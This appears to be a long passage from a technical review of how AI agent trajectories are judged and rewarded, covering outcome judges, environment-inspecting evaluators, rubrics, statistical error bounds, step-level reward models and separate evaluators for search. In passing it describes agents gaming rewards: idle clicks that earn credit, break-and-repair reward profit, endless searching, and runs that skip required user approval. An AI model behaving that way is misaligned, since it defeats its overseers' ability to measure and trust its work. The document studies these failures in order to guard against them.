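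The number of turns had a different effect. Prompted judges were right in 65.8 percent of cases with more than 30 turns, compared with 60.2 percent of cases with five or fewer. Scalar reward models dropped to 52.0 percent on the longest cases. The amount of text may therefore be a bigger problem for prompted judges than the number of turns. Some trajectories don't fit into a request at all. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports errors about request size, image count or context length when whole computer-use trajectories were sent to Claude, Gemini and open models.

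All these accuracies measure agreement with labels from other models, which Wang and colleagues list as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each trajectory received three scores from 1 to 5, and the median became its final score. Cases that were still ambiguous after a second review were dropped, and a further judge had to confirm the order of each pair. Two human annotators also independently chose the better trajectory in 291 pairs as an audit. Their agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. This shows that people can make these choices consistently, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with the model judges, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may simply be disagreements with those judges.

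Even so, an evaluator that is right 70 percent of the time can be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in BFCL v4, a separate test of tool use with its own scoring program. The first attempts scored 48.71 percent. Letting Qwen-Plus choose among the four raised the score to 55.14 percent, about half of the possible gain, since perfect choices would have scored 61.47 percent.

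### Looking beyond the record

Even a complete record can lack the evidence needed to judge the result. A screenshot may show a "Save" button but not whether the file is on the disk. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (February 2026) therefore introduced VAGEN, a system that lets the evaluator look for the missing evidence.

VAGEN's evaluator begins with the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and interpretations, because these may be wrong. If this evidence is clear, the evaluator gives its verdict. Otherwise it looks at earlier screenshots, and if those aren't enough, it runs commands or operates the computer itself. For example, if the task was to buy a certain book, it can open the order page and look for the book.

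The researchers tested VAGEN and several older methods on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and evaluator. Accuracy is how often a method agreed with people about whether the agent had succeeded.

| What the evaluator could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% |
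| Investigation of the environment, with the record as a cross-check (ProRe) | 87.3% |
| The record first, then investigation if needed (VAGEN) | 92.9% |

Seeing more of the record helped the judge, and access to the environment helped further, but seeing more of the agent's own text did not always help. With a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a judge that saw only screenshots was right in 86.7 percent of cases, and adding the agent's textual responses reduced this to 85.3 percent.

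OSWorld-Verified's coded checks again seem to miss successes. They rejected 21 percent of the Claude runs that VAGEN accepted, while people rejected only 6 percent of them.

VAGEN's more accurate verdicts also worked better as training rewards. Training UI-TARS with VAGEN's scores raised its success rate from 22.4 to 34.3 percent, 3.8 points more than training with ProRe's scores, the next-best method. But VAGEN's investigation takes a lot of computation. It took an average of 17.4 steps to judge a run, while the Claude agent took 28.5 steps to attempt the task. The evaluator also needs the environment as the agent left it, and must inspect it without changing the evidence.

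*VeriCUA* (October 2026) takes a similar approach but allows the evaluator to abstain. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the evaluator accepted 7.7 percent of the failed runs, compared with 15.4 percent for a judge given only the record. It reached a verdict in 82 percent of cases, and 95.1 percent of those verdicts were correct. An abstention does little harm when engineers are selecting training data, because they can leave that run out.

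### Rubrics that are harder to fool

Judges that only read the record can also improve with better instructions. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a judge that writes a rubric for the task before it reads the trajectory. The order matters because a model that writes the rubric and scores the run in one step tends to choose criteria that fit what the agent did. For each criterion, the judge then picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It scores the rubric once without the screenshots and once with them, which exposes claims the agent made without evidence.

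The Universal Verifier accepted 1 to 8 percent of failed runs, while two older judges, WebJudge and WebVoyager, accepted at least 22 and 45 percent respectively. The Universal Verifier's verdicts also matched human judgments about as often as human judgments matched each other. Part of the gain may come from the underlying model, since the Universal Verifier uses GPT-5.2 and the other two use the older o4-mini and GPT-4o. Rosset and colleagues credit the design as a whole and attribute roughly half of the improvement during development to better rubrics.

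*Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes a computer-use agent, uses this judge to select training trajectories and adds two checks for faults that a correct final result can hide. One check removes runs that reach the goal inefficiently, and the other removes runs in which the agent should have asked the user for approval but did not.

Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with is an alternative, but it doesn't always help. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six models judged tool calls, and a program supplied the reference verdicts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program less often when given the correct answer.

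Quinn and colleagues derive the rubric from known outcomes instead. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a generic rubric and has a model judge a set of trajectories whose outcomes are known. The model then receives the cases it got wrong, with the true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to cover what it missed. RubricForge keeps a new rubric if it does at least as well as the earlier ones on separate trajectories, and freezes the best one after many rounds. For customer service, the final rubric included checks that the request had been fulfilled and that the tools had returned no errors.

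On 52 failed runs from τ-bench, the judge wrongly passed 9 with the generic rubric and 6 with the new one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "roughly half as often". The three runs that only the generic rubric passed, including the failed flight booking, all ended in a confident message to the customer. Three changes would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in four, so this is weak evidence for the new rubric. The judge was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and with either rubric it passed only 2 of the 10 successful runs. Six of the eight runs it passed with the new rubric were therefore failures.

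### Putting a bound on the errors

Another response is to accept that the evaluator makes mistakes and control how often they lead to a wrong decision. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method for any evaluator that scores a trajectory as it grows. The scores can be poorly calibrated, as long as they differ between successful and unsuccessful runs.

Let $S_1, \dots, S_t$ be the scores up to step $t$. The method compares how likely such scores are in an unsuccessful run ($p_0$) and in a successful one ($p_1$):

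$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)} = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the probability of success given the scores so far, and $\pi$ is the agent's overall success rate. Suppose half of all runs succeed and $g_5$ is 0.2. Then $M_5 = 4$, so these scores are four times as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed.

The method flags a run as soon as $M_t$ passes a threshold. If the probabilities were exact, a threshold of $1/\alpha$ would flag at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs, however long they were. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate $g_t$ from some labelled runs and use others to set the threshold. They record the highest $M_t$ that each successful run in this second group reached, and choose a threshold that nearly all of these runs stay below. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method then flags at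 most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs, where the user chooses $\delta$.

Setting the threshold requires at least $\ln\delta / \ln(1-\alpha)$ successful runs, which is 29 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If only 6.4 percent of runs succeed, as in Li and colleagues' first set of command-line tests, getting 29 successes takes about 450 runs. At $10.8 per run, those runs would cost about $4,900, not counting the labels or the runs needed to estimate $g_t$.

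On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit for false alarms at 40 percent. Using the evaluator's raw scores as probabilities flagged 60 percent of the successful runs and 84 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Their method flagged 31 percent of the successful runs and 78 percent of the unsuccessful ones. They tested only on mathematics and question answering, where runs are much shorter than those of most computer-use agents.

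This guarantee limits how often the method rejects a good run. The judges in AgentRewardBench mostly made the opposite error, accepting bad runs. Users can limit that error instead by reversing the roles of success and failure, but with a poor evaluator, the method will then also reject most of the good runs. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones. Training the agent on the evaluator's scores would change its runs, so users would have to reset the threshold using newly labelled runs.

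### Tasks built to be checked

Engineers can also design tasks whose results are easier to check. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) presents WorkForge, which has produced 16,665 office tasks in 40 professional fields. WorkForge collects real files from the web, extracts facts that a program can confirm, and then writes a task and its checks around them. Code checks exact requirements, such as a value in a table, and a model judges the quality of the written work against the same facts.

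The researchers trained models on 1,000 trajectories selected by the coded checks, by the model judge, or by the average of both scores. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, the models scored 10.9, 11.2 and 15.4 percent respectively. Every training set was the same size, so the gain must come from which trajectories the combined score selected. A likely reason is that the two evaluators make different mistakes. The coded checks can't detect a badly argued report, and the model judge can overlook a wrong number in a well-written one.

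WorkForge's trajectories average 31.8 steps and 76,485 tokens, more than twice the length at which evaluators collapsed on Plan-RewardBench. Its checks avoid much of that problem because they examine the files the agent produced, however long the trajectory is. If an agent produced the right files but also deleted something it should have left alone, the checks would miss the deletion unless someone had written a check for it.

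## The case for scoring each step

An evaluator that scores only finished runs can't detect a failure until the agent has used the compute for the whole run. In *LongRCA Bench*, the median failed run continued for 48 steps after its decisive error. Stopping a 156-step run 48 steps earlier would save about half the tokens that the model reads. Scoring each step makes it possible to stop early. It also lets training discourage only the faulty action, and tree search requires it.

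The idea of scoring each step comes from mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. Lightman and colleagues (2023) then had people check every step of a model's solutions and trained a verifier on their labels. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this performed about 8 percent better than training on final answers.

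### Promise and progress

An agent's action is seldom right or wrong in itself: to post a comment on a website, the agent may first have to leave the page and log in. Xi and colleagues define their alternative standard, the chance of eventual success, with two functions from reinforcement learning. Let $s_n$ be everything the agent has done and observed before its action $a_n$, and let $r$ be the outcome reward. If the policy $\pi$ chooses all later actions, then

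$$Q^\pi(s_n, a_n) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r \mid s_n, a_n\,], \qquad V^\pi(s_n) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,Q^\pi(s_n, a)\,].$$

When $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $Q$ is the chance of success once the agent has taken the action, and $V$ is the chance before it has chosen one. Xi and colleagues call $Q$ the "promise" of a step. Its "progress" is $Q - V$, also known as the advantage. In a deterministic environment such as WebShop, the chance of success before an action equals the chance after the previous one, so progress is the change in promise from one step to the next.

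Suppose an agent starts looking for the black-and-blue sneakers with a 20 percent chance of success:

| Action | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Search for waterproof sneakers | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Open a suitable pair for 80 dollars | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Open the reviews, which add nothing new | 0.80 | 0 |
| Choose black and blue | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Buy | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Opening the reviews has more promise than the search that found the shoes, but it makes no progress. If training rewarded the agent for the promise of each action, this idle click would add 0.80 to its total, and a second would add another 0.80. Rewards for progress total 0.80 over the whole run, with or without the click.

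The distinction doesn't matter when an agent chooses between actions on the same page, because $V$ is the same for all of them. It matters in training, and in beam search when the program compares actions on different pages. Both numbers also depend on the agent. A better shopper might start with a 60 percent chance, so the labels go out of date as the agent learns.

### Estimating the labels without people

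An obvious way to estimate $Q$ is to have the agent finish the task many times from the same point and count the successes. In the version that Xi and colleagues used for comparison, the agent makes 16 fresh attempts after every step, and the step gets the label 1 if any of them succeeds. This takes a lot of computation, and the label is crude because a step that leads to success once in 16 attempts gets the same label as one that always does.

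Their own evaluator, AgentPRM, needs only 16 complete attempts per task and their final scores. The label for each step combines the final score with the evaluator's current predictions for that step and later ones, a technique called temporal-difference learning. If one leaves out discounting, the label for step $n$ of an $N$-step run works out as

$$y_n = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{N-n-1} \lambda^k q_{n+k} \;+\; \lambda^{N-n}\, r,$$

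where $q_j$ is the evaluator's prediction for step $j$ and $\lambda$ is 0.95. Five steps before the end, the outcome has 77 percent of the weight, and 20 steps before the end it has 36 percent. A good search query in a run that later failed for another reason therefore still gets some credit, provided the evaluator has learned from other runs that such queries tend to help.

AgentPRM outputs only the promise. Progress enters through the training loss, which for a single step is

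$$\tfrac{1}{2}e_n^2 + \beta\,(e_n - e_{n-1})^2,$$

where $e_n$ is the prediction's error at step $n$ and $\beta$ is 1. The second term ignores an error that stays the same throughout a run. It penalises errors that change between steps, because those would make an idle click look like progress or a useful one look idle.

Xi and colleagues tested the method in WebShop, in a grid world called BabyAI and in TextCraft, where the agent crafts items from Minecraft recipes. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter agent. The beam searches kept eight candidates and expanded each in eight ways.

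| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent without search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a step model that learns promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

In WebShop, both rival evaluators did better with a narrower four-by-four search, reaching 59.0 percent each. A wider search gives an evaluator more chances to overrate a bad action, and AgentPRM seems to do this less often. The method that makes fresh attempts after each step used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM to produce labels in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, and the resulting evaluators were slightly worse.

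These tasks were short, though, with at most six rounds in WebShop and 20 in the other two environments. Each test also had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the 0.7-point difference in BabyAI is too small to be meaningful.

### Longer searches for information

In *PRInTS*, Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025) trained a step evaluator for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. Their score, "information gain", is progress on a different scale. They have a model try to finish the task eight times from the point before a step and eight times from the point after it, then multiply the change in the success rate by four. If three attempts succeed from before a search and six succeed from after it, the search scores 1.5.

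Eight attempts give a noisy estimate, but the noise rarely puts two steps in the wrong order. Compared with estimates from 32 attempts, using four changed the order of 3.6 percent of pairs, and using 16 changed the order of 1.8 percent. Cost is the bigger problem on long tasks. Li and colleagues' command-line runs averaged 239 rounds, so eight attempts from every round would total 1,912. Even if each attempt cost only half as much as a full run, labelling one trajectory would cost about $10,000.

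Tool outputs soon make the record very long, so PRInTS also writes a running summary. After each step, it updates the summary using the question, the latest tool response and the new step. It then judges the next candidate steps from the summary and the latest response, which keeps its input short. On three of the question sets, the agent averaged 36.0 percent without an evaluator, 39.5 percent with one that read the full record, 44.1 percent with one that read only the last two steps, and 47.2 percent with one that read the summary. A step evaluator therefore lost most of its benefit when it had to read the full record. However, the summary may leave out a detail that matters later, such as whether a hotel price was per night or for the whole stay.

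In the main tests, the agent proposed four possible next steps at a time and took the one PRInTS scored highest. This raised the average of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, from 29.5 to 38.8 percent, and that of an agent already specialised in such searches from 62.9 to 66.8 percent. PRInTS has only 4 billion parameters and was trained on 2,294 pairs of steps. When Lee and colleagues trained the same small model on the same data with yes/no labels instead, Qwen3-32B reached only 31.0 percent, so the finer scores seem to matter.

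Results improved as the number of candidates rose to eight, but declined at 16. With 16 candidates, there was often a search that looked informative, and the evaluator scored it higher than a step that gave the correct answer. The agent then kept searching until it ran out of steps. In one run, it correctly guessed "mice", but PRInTS gave the answer a lower score for lack of evidence. The error lies in estimating the score, not in how the score is defined, because a correct final answer has a success rate of 1, which no further search can exceed.

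### Requirements that depend on one another

In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping* (DARS), Chen and colleagues do not estimate the chance of success at all. They turn the task into a graph of requirements and reward the agent for meeting them. In one of their examples, a customer wants a lotion of a certain size and scent, within a price limit. Size and scent depend on having the right type of product, while price does not. A language model reads the finished trajectory once and marks where each requirement was met, broken or repaired. A fixed formula then computes the agent's progress:

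$$\Phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = e^{-d_i}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of requirements, and $S_i$ is 1 if requirement $i$ is met and 0 otherwise. The distance $d_i$ is the number of links in the graph from $i$ to the nearest broken requirement it depends on. If $i$ depends on no broken requirement, $w_i$ is 1. The reward for a step is the change in $\Phi$.

Suppose the agent has met all four requirements and then picks a body wash instead. The product type now counts for 0, size and scent for 0.37 each, and price still for 1. $\Phi$ falls from 1 to 0.43, so the step costs the agent 0.57, and going back to the lotion earns the same amount. An agent can't profit from breaking and repairing things. (In most runs, Chen and colleagues capped rewards and penalties at 0.3, which weakens this protection, because an agent may earn back a capped loss in several smaller steps.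 In three training runs, the surplus was at most 1.4 percent of all positive credit, and it did not grow.)

The largest gain was in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, where a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with DARS succeeded 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.9 percent after equally long training without it. A 7-billion-parameter agent, which reached 98.1 percent without DARS, gained half a point. In WebShop, DARS mainly helped the smaller agent learn faster, putting it five points ahead after 150 training steps but not after 200. When Chen and colleagues continued training agents that were already good, DARS improved the larger agent by 1.5 points more than the same amount of ordinary training did, but gave the smaller one no extra gain. Most of these comparisons used one training run per method.

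The graph has to match the task. When Chen and colleagues replaced WebShop's graph with a simple chronological chain, success fell from 63.2 to 49.0 percent, because an error then reduced the credit for unrelated later work. On search questions, an agent trained with graph rewards alone eventually made three searches for every question and never answered, much like the agents that kept searching under PRInTS. It outperformed ordinary training, 41.6 to 39.5 percent, only when Chen and colleagues also rewarded it for committing to an answer.

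Annotating the 128 ALFWorld trajectories of one training step, with a prompt of about 7,000 tokens for each, costs about $0.20, or $40 for a 200-step training run. That is about 0.16 cents per trajectory, compared with the $12.66 per trajectory that the human annotators of *TRAIL* earned. For the smaller ALFWorld agent, only failed runs needed annotation, and the number of calls per training step fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved. A training step took 340 to 420 seconds with DARS, compared with 270 to 400 without it.

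The labels contain enough errors to matter. Reviewers checked 54 annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and found 34 correct, 12 with a minor error and eight with a major one. When the same model annotated 1,000 failed trajectories twice, its agreement with itself (Cohen's kappa) was 0.84 on where the agent met a requirement, 0.68 on where it broke one and 0.59 on where it repaired one. Like the human annotators of long trajectories, the model was least consistent about mistakes and their repair. Its prompt also included the outcome, an advantage that an evaluator lacks during a run.

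### What outcomes alone can teach

If step labels cost more than outcome labels, it matters whether they contain anything that an algorithm could not work out from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the advantage of step labels is limited. They compare two sets of data with the same kind of trajectories. One lists the reward for every step, and the other lists only the total. Their main theorem assumes the following:

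- The data are a fixed set of trajectories, which one policy produced independently of one another.
- The total is the sum of hidden step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action.
- The true step rewards are among the reward functions that the learner considers.
- The data cover the states and actions that the new policy would reach. The coefficient $C$ measures this: it is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state and action more often than the old one did.

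The method looks for step scores $\hat r$ whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the learned scores predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}},$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of trajectories, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

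$C$ concerns single steps, not whole trajectories. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the old policy chooses at random, and the new one always chooses the first option. The new policy produces its one trajectory about a million times as often as the old policy does. But if the state records only the step number, the new policy takes the first option at each step only twice as often, so $C$ is 2.

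Errors can cancel out within a single trajectory, since a score that is too high early in a run and too low later can still give the right total. But many trajectories pass through the same state, and they combine different beginnings with different endings. Errors can cancel in all of these combinations only if the error of each part is nearly constant.

That argument depends on different trajectories sharing states. In WebShop, the current page and the chosen options might serve as such a state. But for a language model, the state is usually the whole history, as in the definition of $s_n$ above, so trajectories that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories, which can get exponentially worse with the horizon. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long tasks.

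Even where it holds, learning from outcome labels can require many more trajectories than learning from step labels. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) puts the increase at one extra factor of the horizon, which with 239 rounds could mean hundreds of times as many trajectories in the worst case. Each trajectory needs one label instead of 239, so the total number of labels may be about the same, but somebody still has to pay for the extra runs. The paper also proves that some outcomes that are not sums of step scores, such as success only if every step succeeds, can require exponentially many trajectories even with good coverage.

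Jia and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent collects new data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar near-equivalence under a coverage condition, but also gives examples of problems where learning from outcomes is exponentially harder than learning from step scores.

Jia and colleagues' results favor scoring steps by progress rather than promise. They prove that the policy that earns the most total progress, measured against any fixed policy, is also the best policy for the original task. They also construct a task in which rewarding promise produces a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the full reward. The idle click in the shoe shop illustrates how this can happen.

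The theorem therefore weakens the case for paying people to label steps, but has little effect on the case for scoring steps. The paper's method derives step scores from outcomes, and AgentPRM and PRInTS also learn theirs from outcomes. Early stopping and tree search require step scores before the run ends, regardless of how those scores are produced.

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether rewarding each step improves training. On maths problems, they trained one model with DARS rewards at each step and another with a single reward per solution, derived from the same annotations. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with step rewards averaged 58.2 percent, compared with 56.9 percent for the one trained with single rewards. At 4 billion, the averages were 79.5 and 79.1 percent, a difference within the noise. The smaller model had scored 57.5 percent before any training, so even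 its gain from step rewards was within the noise.

All these ways of avoiding human step labels require a known outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a judge trained on outcomes learns little about the steps if it can guess the outcome without checking them, or if success depends only loosely on whether each step is right. An open-ended research project may not produce an outcome for months. Until then, someone has to judge the steps on their merits, as in Farquhar and colleagues' proposal to reward approved steps.

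## The case for a separate evaluator that chooses among trajectories

Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns text, so engineers often can't use scores to retrain an agent. They can still have the agent attempt a task several times and use a second, much smaller model to choose the best attempt. This evaluator has to produce one number per trajectory instead of the right action at every step, which should be simpler to learn if judging is easier than acting. It can score the work of several agents, including ones released after it was trained, and its owner can change its criteria without changing the agent.

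Chen and colleagues make this case in *ARMAP* and add that people don't have to label any data, because language models can produce the evaluator's training examples.

### Training pairs without annotators

The evaluator learns from pairs of a successful and a failed trajectory, which ARMAP makes in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3 70B, reads a description of the agent's surroundings and proposes a task that someone could do there.
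2. An agent that runs on the same model attempts the task, and often does something else instead.
3. The model reads the record and rewrites the instruction to match what the agent actually did.
4. The model changes some of the actions, so that the new trajectory no longer fulfils the rewritten instruction.

In one of the resulting pairs, the instruction is to buy two 4-ohm, 6-watt speaker units for less than $50. The agent buys a 6-watt model for $28.36 in the good trajectory and a 20-watt model for $42.66 in the bad one.

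The third step allows the method to work with a weak agent, because even a failed attempt at one task is a correct response to some other instruction. The method also doesn't need a program that contains the correct answers. But nobody checks the rewritten instructions, so an inaccurate one gives the evaluator a wrong label.

Chen and colleagues made 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, and 37,885 for the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. Making the pairs took 22 million tokens, about as many as two runs in Li and colleagues' first command-line tests. The evaluator is VILA, an open model with 3 billion parameters that reads text and images. They trained it on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

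### What the evaluator adds

The researchers used the scores in best-of-N, Reflexion and Monte Carlo tree search. In Reflexion, an older method, the agent writes down what went wrong in a poor attempt and tries again with these notes, until an attempt scores above a threshold. The researchers had to set this threshold separately for different tasks and agents. Monte Carlo tree search records, for each action in each state, the highest score of any trajectory that included it. It then returns to actions that have scored well or have rarely been tried.

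The table shows average scores across the three environments. In greedy decoding, the agent makes one attempt and always takes its most probable next token.

| Agent | Greedy decoding | Reflexion | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 37.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 8B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi 3.8B | 17.5 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

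Tree search had the best average for three of the four agents. Llama 8B had a higher average with best-of-N, because tree search did worse on ScienceWorld and the Game of 24.

The gains behind these averages varied widely between environments. Llama 70B's gain came from WebShop, where tree search raised its score from 50.4 to 66.8, and from the Game of 24, where it solved 24 percent of the puzzles instead of 6. On ScienceWorld it gained at most one point. Phi gained most on ScienceWorld, going from 9.5 to 28.3 on the "seen" set of tasks and from 6.5 to 24.3 on the "unseen" set.

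### Changing the target at run time

With a separate evaluator, a user can ask for something new without any retraining. To find cheaper products, Chen and colleagues had the search maximise

$$R(x,h) - \text{price}(h)$$

instead of $R(x,h)$ alone. With Llama 70B and tree search, the average price fell from 97.9 to 69.0 dollars, and the average WebShop reward fell from 66.8 to 62.4. The agent thus kept about three quarters of its lead over greedy decoding, which paid 102.4 dollars on average. Subtracting the number of actions instead shortened the average trajectory from 4.5 to 4.0 actions and cost 1.3 points of reward. (The paper's text credits this length penalty with the lower price, but its table shows that the price penalty was responsible.)

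A user could set such a penalty separately for every purchase. But the evaluator's scores have no natural unit, and the published formula has no weight for the price. Someone therefore has to choose how many dollars one point of score is worth, and choose again each time the evaluator is retrained.

### Ten attempts against one

The agents with an evaluator could explore up to ten trajectories in WebShop and ScienceWorld and up to 100 in the Game of 24, while the agents without one made a single attempt. The gains in the table therefore combine the effects of a good evaluator and many more attempts. A fairer test would compare the evaluator with other ways of choosing among the same attempts, such as a majority vote. In the Game of 24, a few lines of code could pick out a correct answer by checking that it uses the four numbers and equals 24.

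One of the paper's additional experiments does hold the number of attempts equal. On the seen tasks of ScienceWorld, the researchers replaced the trained 3B evaluator with a prompted Llama 70B, which is more than 20 times as large. With Phi as the agent, tree search scored 28.3 with the trained evaluator and 26.5 with the prompted one, while best-of-N scored 20.0 and 16.0. A small trained evaluator can therefore do at least as well as a large prompted one with a fraction of the compute. This is the paper's best evidence for training an evaluator.

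A second experiment compares training an evaluator with training an agent. The researchers fine-tuned the same 3B model on the successful trajectories and ran it as an agent, and it scored 18.6. They conclude that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model, because the score with the reward model was 28.3. But the 28.3 came from a search over up to ten trajectories, with a second model, Phi, proposing the actions. With best-of-N the difference was only 1.4 points, and the fine-tuned model might have closed it if it had also had ten attempts and some way to choose among them.

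The tasks were also short, with a limit of ten actions per trajectory, far fewer than in a typical run of Li and colleagues' command-line tests.

The synthetic failures may be too easy to recognise. The bad trajectory in a ScienceWorld example contains the actions "connect painting to kitchen" and "connect agent to bathtub", and the one in a Game of 24 example contains the equation −2 × 2 = 4. An evaluator can learn to reject such obvious errors without learning to detect subtler ones, such as a competent agent buying an item in the wrong size.

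Results with less training data fit this suspicion. With a fifth of the ScienceWorld pairs, best-of-N gave Llama 70B a score of 52.1 on the seen tasks, and with a twenty-fifth, 50.6. A single random attempt by the same agent scored 53.9, so these evaluators did worse than choosing at random, although the paper presents their scores as a sign that the method works with little data. The evaluator trained on the least data still raised Phi's score from 10.0 for a random attempt to 13.9, probably because weak agents make more of the crude mistakes that the synthetic failures contain. For Llama 70B, even the full set of pairs gave a best-of-N score of 57.3, against 57.2 for greedy decoding. The score rose to 61.2 only with a larger evaluator of 13 billion parameters.

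Chen and colleagues also describe some of the evaluator's mistakes. It missed a requirement about fluoride hidden in a product description, and it gave more weight to colour than to size when scoring an agent's purchase of a blackout shade. It also couldn't tell whether a dragonfly or a chipmunk lives longer. The researchers suggest training the evaluator on more complicated instructions and letting a prompted language model correct its scores where general knowledge matters.

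### Evaluators on unfamiliar tasks

ARMAP trains a new evaluator for each environment. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, asked whether one evaluator could also help on tasks that it had never met. They compared three kinds, all based on Llama 3 8B:

- The "explicit" evaluator learns a value for every state. An agent explores each training task by tree search, and the value of a state is the average final reward of the attempts that passed through it.
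- The "implicit" evaluator learns only from the final rewards of 16 attempts per task. Its score for a step is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$, which measures how much more probable the action is under the trained model $\pi_\theta$ than under the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
- The third evaluator is the untrained model with a prompt that asks it to pick the best trajectory.

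To collect values for the explicit evaluator, the search has to divide its effort between promising states and neglected ones. At each branch it moves to the state $s$ with the highest

$$V(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\text{parent})}{1 + N(s)}},$$

where $V$ is the value so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is 0.5. Suppose the search has visited the parent 30 times. A state with a value of 0.6 and 20 visits gets 0.80, while one with a value of 0.4 and only two visits gets 0.93, so the search tries the second. Xia and colleagues ran 40 such rounds per task and discarded states with fewer than three visits.

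This method needs more outside help than ARMAP's. The environment must provide a true reward at the end of each attempt, and the exploring agent first learned from about 3,100 expert trajectories.

An untuned Llama 3 8B, acting greedily, averaged 52.7 on nine sets of tasks. When the explicit evaluator chose among five attempts, the average rose to 61.5. The average was 54.7 with the implicit evaluator and 52.1 with the prompted one, slightly below the greedy result. The explicit evaluator had trained on only three of the nine sets. On the other six, it raised five scores, for example from 52.1 to 70.6 in BabyAI, and lowered the score on a set of planning games from 37.7 to 33.3.

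The researchers also trained policies and evaluators on one environment at a time and tested each in all three training environments. The table shows the change in score. Each tuned policy acts alone, while each evaluator chooses among five attempts by an untuned policy.

| What was trained, and where | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, on WebShop | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
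| Policy, on ALFWorld | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| Policy, on ScienceWorld | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| Evaluator, on WebShop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| Evaluator, on ALFWorld | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| Evaluator, on ScienceWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

In unfamiliar environments, the tuned policies lost 33 points on average and the evaluators gained 4. Xia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a policy repeat the action phrases in its training data and suppresses others that would be valid elsewhere. Small wording changes in the list of ALFWorld commands support this. When they changed "clean … with" to "clean … using", and did the same for heating and cooling, one tuned agent's success rate fell from 67.2 to 21.6 percent, while the untuned agent with an evaluator stayed at 54.5 percent.

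Part of this advantage follows from the design. An evaluator can only choose among attempts by the original policy, so even a useless one does little damage on average, while fine-tuning can destroy abilities that the policy had. But in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, tuning the policy on the same environment helped more than training an evaluator there. The two methods can be combined. A policy tuned on all three environments scored 71.6 in ALFWorld by itself and 94.8 when the explicit evaluator chose among five of its attempts.

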